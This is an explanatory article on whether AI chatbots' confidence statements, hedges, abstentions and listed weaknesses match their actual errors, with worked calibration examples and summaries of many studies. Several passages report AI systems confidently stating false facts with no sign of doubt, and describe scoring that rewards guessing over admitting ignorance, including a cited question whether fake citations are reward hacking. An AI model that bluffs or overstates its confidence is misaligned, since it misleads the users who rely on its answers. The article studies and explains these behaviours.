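# Checking whether an AI system flags its real areas of ignorance or only the ones that are easy to name

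## What does it mean for an AI system to flag its ignorance, and how can the flags mislead?

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give signs of where their answers may be wrong. A chatbot may attach a percentage to an answer, put "I think" in front of it, decline to answer, or list its weaknesses when asked. Researchers test whether these signs match the system's actual errors by comparing them with answers graded right or wrong. There is some reason to doubt the signs, because anyone who has read a newspaper article about chatbots can name recent events and medical advice as risky subjects without having tested a system. A system trained on such articles can produce the same list, which may have little to do with its own errors.

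### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next. To answer a question, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, written for life scientists, describes how developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. This collection ends at some date, called the training cutoff, and doesn't cover later events. Developers then fine-tune the model to be helpful and follow instructions, typically using people's judgements of its answers.

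Pre-training teaches a model to produce plausible continuations, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, but nothing in the procedure checks whether they are true. When the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still a fluent sentence that looks confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain which sentences are likely to be wrong. Spelling and grammar recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them almost without error. It also rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because the text mentions the capital many times. But a birthday that appears only once can't be inferred from a pattern, and a model fresh from pre-training will tend to make up a date in the same form as a correct one. Ignorance here means only that the system lacks what it would need to answer correctly,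 whether or not anything inside it registers the lack.

### The four kinds of flag

A flag is any sign of doubt that a system gives about an answer or a subject. The most explicit kind is a low stated confidence, which the system gives as a number or a phrase when a tester asks how likely its answer is to be right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such numbers as easy to obtain for any sort of task but systematically too high.

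Few ordinary users ask for a confidence percentage. They see hedges instead, which are signs of doubt in the wording of the answer itself. Hedges can be quite informative where they occur. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted answers that two models had given from memory by the words around them. When the Qwen model wrote that it was confident, it was right 79.9% of the time. With "I believe" or "likely", this fell to 41.7%, and with "not sure" or "possibly", to 28.3%. But 67% of its answers carried no such wording, and those were right only 58.7% of the time. By these counts, about 73% of the model's wrong answers had no verbal marker of confidence or doubt.

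An AI system abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks knowledge or information. Refusing a dangerous request for safety reasons is a separate matter. Systems differ greatly in how often they abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, though it answered almost the same share correctly (22%, compared with 24% for o4-mini).

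Frequent abstention doesn't prove that a system recognises gaps in its own knowledge, because the questions themselves may be defective. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, asked 18 models to distinguish questions that nobody could answer as worded from questions that were sound but beyond the model. On tasks that need factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at recognising the defective questions and 29.0 at recognising its own limits. Each score combines how many of the relevant cases a model catches with how often its label is correct. Defects in a question are visible in its text, unlike gaps in the model's knowledge.

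The remaining kind of flag is an entry in a list of weaknesses, which covers a whole subject rather than a particular answer. Standard medical disclaimers are similarly general, even though they are attached to single answers. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers 35,055 responses from 41 models to mental health vignettes. Of these, 85% advised consulting a professional, and 11% said the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. The advice appeared in 95% of responses when a patient or caregiver seemed to be writing, and in 66% when the same vignette came from a clinician. The difference is sensible because the clinician is already a professional, but it means the advice depends on who is asking, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) counts only explicit statements about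 the model's limitations as disclaimers, not suggestions to see a doctor.

### Comparing flags with errors

To find out whether flags fall on errors, a tester needs ground truth, meaning correct answers from a source independent of the system. The tester can then measure the calibration and discrimination of the system's stated confidence. Calibration is good if about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is good if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. A system can do perfectly on one measure and fail on the other. If it attaches 70% to every answer and gets 70% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the errors. Discrimination is perfect when every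 right answer gets 99% and every wrong one gets 95%, but the 95% is badly misleading because all of those answers are wrong.

The usual measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1. The measure also works for flags that are either present or absent, with ties counting as half. A simpler measure is the share of wrong answers that were flagged.

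An AI system sometimes fails to flag ignorance that it could have flagged. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement across repeated answers is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but each answer on its own was just a date. Other errors come with no sign of doubt even when someone asks for one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that orders groceries and books the delivery. Every step returns a success code, and the agent reviews its work and states a confidence of 0.90, but the task has failed because the agent left out the delivery slot and the date defaulted to today.

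The line between these two cases depends on how hard the tester looks, so "no sign of doubt" means only that the tester's methods detected none. The difference still matters because doubt that shows up on repeated asking might be expressed in the answers, while an error without any such trace can be found only by comparing the answer with ground truth.

### An invented example

Suppose a tester asks an AI system 1,000 questions, grades the answers and notes which ones the system flagged. The tester then groups the questions by shared features into four areas. The system and its numbers are invented to illustrate one point.

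| Area | Questions | Wrong | Flagged | Wrong among flagged | Unflagged | Wrong among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | 100 | 70 | 90 | 63 (70%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Medical advice | 200 | 10 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| Details of familiar subjects | 300 | 90 | 10 | 3 (30%) | 290 | 87 (30%) |
| Everything else | 400 | 20 | 20 | 1 (5%) | 380 | 19 (5%) |
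| All questions | 1,000 | 190 | 220 | 72 (33%) | 780 | 118 (15%) |

The flags look useful if you read only the bottom row. Flagged answers are wrong 33% of the time and unflagged ones 15%, so a flag seems to signal about twice the risk of error. Discrimination is about 0.60, which is modest but better than chance.

The other rows are evidence against this reading. Within every area, flagged and unflagged answers are wrong equally often (discrimination is 0.5), so the flags contain information about an answer's topic but none about which answers within a topic are wrong. An answer about a recent event, for example, has a 70% chance of being wrong whether or not it is flagged. The whole difference in the bottom row comes from the system putting 90 of its 220 flags in the one area where most answers are wrong. Without that area, flagged answers are wrong *less* often (9 of 130, or 7%) than unflagged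 ones (111 of 770, or 14%).

Researchers have met this problem in other forms. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. They warned in a footnote that a model might be learning how hard the question is in general, rather than whether it has the answer itself. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetical example. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. If every response to the easy question scores one and every response to the hard question scores zero, discrimination is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. The paper concerns certainty computed from a model's word probabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to certainty the model states.

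Pooled results from five real models look much like the invented ones in the bottom row of the table. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each question came in a complete version and in a version without its main reference. The researchers coded the hedges that the models produced unprompted. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. Discrimination was 0.56, and 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge.

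Real hedges do seem to reflect a little more than topic knowledge, though. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the difference persisted in an analysis that allowed each question and each model its own baseline rate of hedging. The invented system is therefore an extreme case. The study is limited because its coding did not count words such as "likely" as hedges, two raters scored only 600 of the 5,620 responses in common, and it tested no proprietary systems.

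### What topic-level flags are good for, and where they fail

A flag that reflects only the topic can still be useful. If 70% of a system's answers about recent events are wrong, a user should look those events up, even if the flag doesn't distinguish the bad answers from the good. In medicine, warnings are justified partly by the stakes, since a 5% error rate is alarming for questions about drug doses. Knowing which questions are hard also helps in deciding where to direct effort. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many attempts each question deserved, and certainty near the end to weight the votes among them. Accuracy rose slightly, from 78.71% to 79.54%, while generated text fell by 82.4%.

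But a user could get equally good advice without the system. In the invented example, a printed notice to check everything after the cutoff date would cover all 70 errors in that area with 100 checks. The system's own flags cover 63 errors with 90 checks, so both find 0.7 errors per check. Such a notice is a generic baseline, a prediction of errors made without consulting the system, and these flags do no better.

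Real systems don't reliably flag even this gap, which is the easiest to name. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study by TRT Haber, one of the chatbots, DeepSeek, named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

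In the invented example, the serious damage is among details of familiar subjects, which account for 87 of the 118 errors without a flag. A careful user who checks every flagged answer will make 220 checks and correct 72 errors, but will miss those 87. Even a user who knows the pooled result, that 15% of unflagged answers are wrong, will underestimate the error rate in this area, where it is 30%. A missing flag here is no evidence that an answer is right, because the system flags only 3 of the area's 90 errors and flags right answers at the same rate. Most users will be less careful, and after seeing the system warn them about elections and medicines, they may reasonably take a missing flag elsewhere as a good sign.

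In these cases too, a reader couldn't tell from the subject of the question that the model would get it wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a specific title, and none got the title or the year right. Full Fact found that several models stated rules for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied to all of it. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested models with more than 22,000 prompts about public services. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the models attempted every query and rarely indicated that they didn't have an answer. One of them, the small Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who believed this would have gone to the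 trouble and expense of getting an order they didn't need.

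## Why would a system name some gaps and miss others?

Llama 3.1 8B gave its wrong rule about birth certificates without expressing doubt, yet chatbots attach a warning to most of their answers about mental health. Four causes could produce this unevenness. A system may copy the way people express doubt, its developers may have rewarded it for guessing, a familiar name may make it less cautious, and some gaps may be easier for it to detect than others. More than one cause can affect the same answer, so evidence for one is not evidence against the rest.

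### Imitation of how people express doubt

Language models learn from text in which people hedge, so they may simply hedge where people do. Lindsey (2026) makes a similar point about introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The training text contains many examples of people examining their own thoughts, so a model can talk as if it were examining its own, whether or not it is.

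This idea is hard to test on a commercial chatbot because fine-tuning has already changed how the chatbot expresses doubt. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model from scratch, with no fine-tuning, on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The training text had 1.56 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and no English letters or Arabic numerals. They measured the probability the model assigned to text about real and invented history, and how often it wrote phrases such as "not known" or "never heard of".

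Their measure of surprise is perplexity. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). If two tokens get probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely tokens. A higher perplexity means the text was less expected.

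Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on older English and Japanese models, which also had no fine-tuning. The perplexity column below shows the average perplexity for invented history divided by the average for real history, so a value above 1 means the invented events were more surprising.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity ratio | Doubt phrases, familiar questions | Doubt phrases, unfamiliar questions |
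|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' model (318 million parameters) | Classical Chinese | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, four sizes (124 million to 1.56 billion) | English web pages | 1.70 to 2.51 | 2.7% to 5.7% | 3.7% to 4.7% |
| rinna, three sizes (110 million to 1.3 billion) | Japanese Wikipedia and web text | 0.55 to 1.57 | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 0.7% |

The Classical Chinese model expressed doubt more often on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what it should do. Chen and colleagues trace this to a convention in the old texts, where an official says "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed, confident answer. The model learned the phrase as part of that question-and-answer format. When asked what Bitcoin is, it had no such format to follow and wrote about the ritual jade of the Zhou dynasty. The English models hedged at about the same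 low rate on both kinds of question. The Japanese models hardly hedged at all, which fits the encyclopaedic style of much of their training text.

Perplexity, however, rose for invented history in all but the two smallest Japanese models of the eight tested. For the Classical Chinese model, it averaged 31.3 on 92 real events and 74.7 on 92 invented ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. It rose to 132.8 when a real event came with a fictional addition, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. So these models contained some statistical trace of what was unfamiliar, but their wording did not reflect it.

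I would not lean on this study too heavily for modern systems.

The largest model in Chen and colleagues' study has 1.56 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against roughly 600 billion for DeepSeek-V3, and none of the eight models had the fine-tuning that every commercial chatbot gets. The reversed pattern in Classical Chinese is based on seven snapshots of a single training run, and the researchers call it suggestive. They also claim that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model hedges, which is more than they showed. Their models differ in language, size, test questions and the list of phrases counted as doubt, so the training text is only one of several possible reasons why some hedge more than others. Perplexity here measures how unexpected an odd statement is to the model, which isn't quite the same as whether the model lacks the answer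 to a question.

Some evidence also suggests that larger models do more than imitate. Lindsey inserted a pattern representing a concept into the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Nothing in the text revealed the concept, so their reports must have depended partly on their internal state. But noticing an inserted concept is a different task from noticing a missing fact.

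Chen and colleagues' results make it plausible that today's chatbots warn about recent events and medicine because people so often give such warnings, but the study didn't test this.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing on 1,000 such questions scores about 100 points and produces about 900 false birthdays, while abstaining scores zero. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

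Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer then costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

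Training experiments support the claim that rewards shape abstention. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding a model only for right answers improved its accuracy but eliminated abstention. When the rewards were +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model learned to abstain because it was mostly wrong early in training, and it then stopped improving. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

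In one study, small models abstained more when the prompt explicitly offered that option, but they largely ignored the prompt's scoring rule, which set the penalty for errors. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have made the models more cautious. The models still barely took the threshold into account when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right.

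Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later tested four frontier models, which abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, though, all four scored worse than a model that abstained on everything would have, so stating the scoring rule in the prompt is not enough. These results don't refute the original argument, because it concerns the scoring that developers optimise for throughout training, and a line in a prompt can't undo that.

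*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises the more basic objection that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes of false answers but don't separate the two empirically. A model that invents a citation may have been rewarded for bluffing, or it may have no way to tell that the citation is false.

The incentive also explains why flags are scarce overall better than it explains why they are uneven across topics. If every test penalizes "I don't know" equally, flags should be scarce on every topic. Developers might cause the unevenness by rewarding caution about medicine and correct answers about everything else, but that is a guess about their training methods.

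Better scoring wouldn't fix the problem on its own either. In the invented example, the system gets 70% of the 300 questions about details of familiar subjects right, but it can't tell which ones. With the threshold at 0.5, answering earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per question, so the best policy is to answer all 300 and leave 90 errors unflagged. With the threshold at 0.75, answering loses an average of 0.2 points per question, so the best policy is to abstain on all 300 and give up 210 right answers. Neither threshold gets the system to flag only the 90 errors.

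Kalai and colleagues' account of pre-training may explain why such errors are hard to name in advance. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appeared only once, a model fresh from pre-training should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. The same goes for other facts that follow no pattern. Facts that appeared once are scattered across every subject, and journalists don't warn readers about them as a group.

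### Familiar names

A person's name can appear thousands of times in the training text while a particular fact about that person appears once or never. If a model treats the familiar name as a sign that it has learned the fact, it will answer when it should say it doesn't know.

Researchers have found an internal mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models that could work this way. *Do I Know This Entity?*, published in late 2024 by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, describes patterns that responded to names the model could recall facts about, and others that responded to names it could not. When the researchers strengthened the "known" pattern, the model made up facts about unknown people and works. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made it decline questions about well-known ones.

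Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. By default, the model tends to decline factual questions, but recognising a name suppresses this tendency. It answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his.

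This explanation fits the missing flags better than imitation or scoring does, because it predicts that systems will fail to flag their ignorance of obscure details about well-known subjects. Three chatbots gave false titles for Kalai's dissertation, which fits this pattern, though nobody traced what happened inside those models.

It is unclear how common this mechanism is. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between, which largely excluded familiar names with most of their facts missing. Anthropic's researchers say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Karpathy case is a single example. Neither group estimated what share of a model's ordinary errors this mechanism causes.

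### Gaps that are visible in the question

A system may name some gaps more easily because they are visible in the material it receives. For example, a question may rest on a false premise, or a wall in a photograph may hide the object the question is about. Ren and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash recognised defective questions far better than its own limits, which is consistent with this explanation.

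In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) studied this with models that answer questions about video. They used a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of test items. One item in each pair shows everything needed to answer its question. In the other, a wall blocks the view, the video stops before the outcome, or the question makes no sense, so the right response is to abstain. They tested sixteen models, at first without mentioning in the prompt that abstaining was allowed.

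The models rarely abstained, and how often they did depended heavily on what was missing. They abstained on 27.0% of the unanswerable videos in three scenarios with a visible obstruction, but on 4.9% in twelve scenarios where the information was absent without anything obviously hiding it. The rate reached 41.4% when two balls entered a tunnel and the question was which came out first. No model abstained when the question was whether a block would slide off.

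The models caught flaws in the wording even more easily. On average, they caught impossible questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. When asked for "the weight of the red color", Qwen3-VL Instruct replied that a colour has no weight. But when asked where a ball had ended up in a video that stopped too early to show it, the same model described the ball tipping a plank towards the right-hand bin.

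In one scenario, the gap is in the model rather than the video. The models had to name the colour on top of a tumbling die. Even when the video showed the answer, they were right only 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing among six colours, yet they abstained on just 1.8% of those videos. The picture had no missing information to prompt doubt.

Pramono and colleagues offer three hypotheses to explain these differences. Models may abstain when an outcome breaks the expected pattern, they may guess more freely when there are only a few possible answers, and a visible obstruction may signal to them that something is missing. The researchers formed these hypotheses by comparing scenarios after the test, and they ran no experiment that changed one factor at a time.

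The third hypothesis is uncertain for several reasons. One of the three scenarios with a visible obstruction, a hidden collision, drew abstentions only 3.8% of the time, so the high average comes from the other two. The comparison also uses an early version of the benchmark. When the researchers reviewed that version's 226 pairs of obstruction videos, they corrected 22 and discarded 24. Elsewhere the paper describes a wall or similar obstruction in all of the scenarios, which makes the distinction between the three and the other twelve less clear. Google's Gemma 4 E4B abstained on 56.3% of the videos that stopped early but on only 11.7% of those with a blocked view, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

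The models fail partly because they are in the habit of answering. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, abstention rose to 67.9% in the scenarios with a visible obstruction and 34.9% in the others, so the difference between visible and silent gaps remained. The information needed to abstain was often available. In the three models that the researchers examined, internal states distinguished answerable from unanswerable items even when the models expressed no doubt in their answers.

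### The human parallel

People also judge their own minds by indirect signs. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their behaviour with common theories about what influences a choice, since outsiders who had only heard a situation described gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. The outsiders' answers serve the same purpose as a generic baseline for an AI system. A self-report that is no better than a stranger's guess gives no sign of special access to one's own mind.

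Asher Koriat studied judgements of knowledge in *How Do We Know That We Know?* (1993). He had people memorise nonsense strings of letters, recall what they could, and rate how likely they were to recognise the full string later. Their ratings rose with the number of letters they recalled, whether or not the letters were right. Judging knowledge by how much comes to mind works well for people because most of what they recall is correct, but it fails when a question brings a lot of false material to mind. A familiar name seems to have had a similar effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

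The parallel between people and language models is limited in several ways. Nisbett and Wilson were writing about the causes of behaviour, and a person who can't say why they chose a pair of stockings may still know that they have forgotten a phone number. Koriat's cue works because a person who doesn't have the answer usually recalls little or nothing. A language model can always produce a fluent continuation, so the ease of its answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. People also get feedback on their errors. Someone who says they are bad with names has probably embarrassed themselves many times by forgetting one, whereas a chatbot asked about its weaknesses usually has no record of its past errors.

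## How is stated confidence scored against actual errors?

Two hypothetical systems each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. System P states 80% confidence in every answer. System Q states 95% confidence in its 80 right answers and 60% in its 20 wrong ones. P is perfectly calibrated but gives no sign of which answers are wrong. Q is miscalibrated, since none of its answers at 60% are right, yet a user who checks those 20 answers will catch every error. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar pair to show that the most common measure of calibration favours the less useful system.

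In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, c is the stated confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

### Calibration error and its bins

A tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, then plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. On this plot, called a reliability diagram, the points of a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal and those of an overconfident system lie below it.

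Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin b weighted by its number of answers n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

All of P's answers fall in one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so its ECE is 0. Q has a gap of 0.05 on 80 answers and 0.60 on the other 20, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

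ECE depends on the choice of bins. With one wide bin from 50% to 100%, Q's average confidence is 88% and its accuracy 80%, so its ECE falls to 0.08. The underconfidence on right answers cancels part of the overconfidence on wrong ones. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found a similar dependence in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Its ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Bins with very few answers are also unreliable. If a perfectly calibrated system has only ten answers at 80%, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, by chance.

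### LifeEval and the effect of difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

The researchers built one of the sets, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare the model's stated confidence with that figure instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

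For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the twenty-year range, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, but the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while the actual probability rose by 82. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect. Averaging over easy and hard questions understates the effect, because overconfidence on hard questions offsets underconfidence on easy ones.

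The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8% when the true figure was 53.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 53.4% when the true figure was 53.8%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

LifeEval is a weak test of whether a system detects its own ignorance, because the difficulty is visible in the question. A guess is obviously less likely to be right to within one year than to within twenty. The researchers also dropped 54 responses across their tests in which models flagged uncertainty with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them.

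### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

P scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Q scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.074, less than half as much, even though its ECE is worse.

A system gets its best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the expected penalty for stating c is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p) and is lowest when c = p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE isn't one, because any system can get a perfect ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, as P does.

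The Brier score splits into three parts. Group the answers by the exact confidence stated, so that n_k answers have confidence c_k and a share a_k of them are right. If a is the overall share of right answers, then

Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term is reliability, which, despite its name, gets larger as calibration gets worse. The second is resolution, which is large when accuracy differs greatly between confidence levels. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on how many answers are right. For P, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.16. For Q, it is 0.074 − 0.16 + 0.16. Q's resolution is at its maximum and cancels the uncertainty term, so its entire score comes from miscalibration.

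Because of the uncertainty term, a system can get a good Brier score just by being accurate. A system that reports 100% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time scores 0.05. This is better than Q's score, even though the system flags none of its errors.

### ConfidenceBench

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of single words from well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Each model answered every question three times. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse.

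The table shows six of the models and the one human tester. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show what each would have scored by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, and how much its actual confidence improved on that score.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
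| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best Brier score, but Claude's stated confidence contributed about twice as much to its result. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did well largely because it got more answers right. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored just as well by stating the same confidence for every answer, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better that way.

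Even a real improvement may come only from recognising the type of question. One of the unknowable questions asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt told models that 25 means guessing randomly among the four options, so a model that recognised such a question only had to copy the number. The human tester got 88% of the arithmetic questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word-recall ones and 28% of the unknowable ones. (These average 66%, not the 70.5% that the paper reports overall.) Stating the matching percentage for every question in a category would score 0.157, substantially better than the 0.224 for always stating 66%, even though this confidence can't separate right from wrong answers within any category.

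It is also unclear how refusals were scored. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say they scored them as guesses at 25%, but their results table counts only the answers models gave (488 out of 600 for GPT-5 Nano). Most refusals on the word-recall questions were about copyright rather than missing knowledge.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Psychologists call answering a question the Type-1 task and judging one's own answer the Type-2 task. Researchers therefore call the earlier measure of discrimination, which compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs, the Type-2 AUROC. If R answers are right and W are wrong, its formula is

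AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (R × W).

P and Q each have 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. P gives both answers in every pair the same confidence, so it scores 0.5. Q always gives the right answer higher confidence, so it scores 1. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it.

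Only the order of the confidence values affects AUROC. If Q stated 2% for its right answers and 1% for its wrong ones, its AUROC would still be 1. Calibration can also improve without any gain in discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included the Brier penalty. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC didn't rise.

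A high AUROC may reflect only knowledge of which questions are hard, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of two questions. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions, each with a difficulty drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and generated ten answers to each. They set the confidence in each answer to the chance of answering that question correctly, so it was identical for all ten answers, right or wrong. This confidence still scored an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01.

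Xia and colleagues also checked whether models' actual confidence depends on the answer they give. They had 11 models answer each question ten times, then compared the confidence given to answers that differed in meaning with the confidence given to answers that shared a meaning. A change of meaning changed stated confidence by an average of only 0.03 on one set of questions and 0.07 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models apparently based their confidence mostly on the question. This isn't always a fault, because a model undecided between two answers should give them similar confidence.

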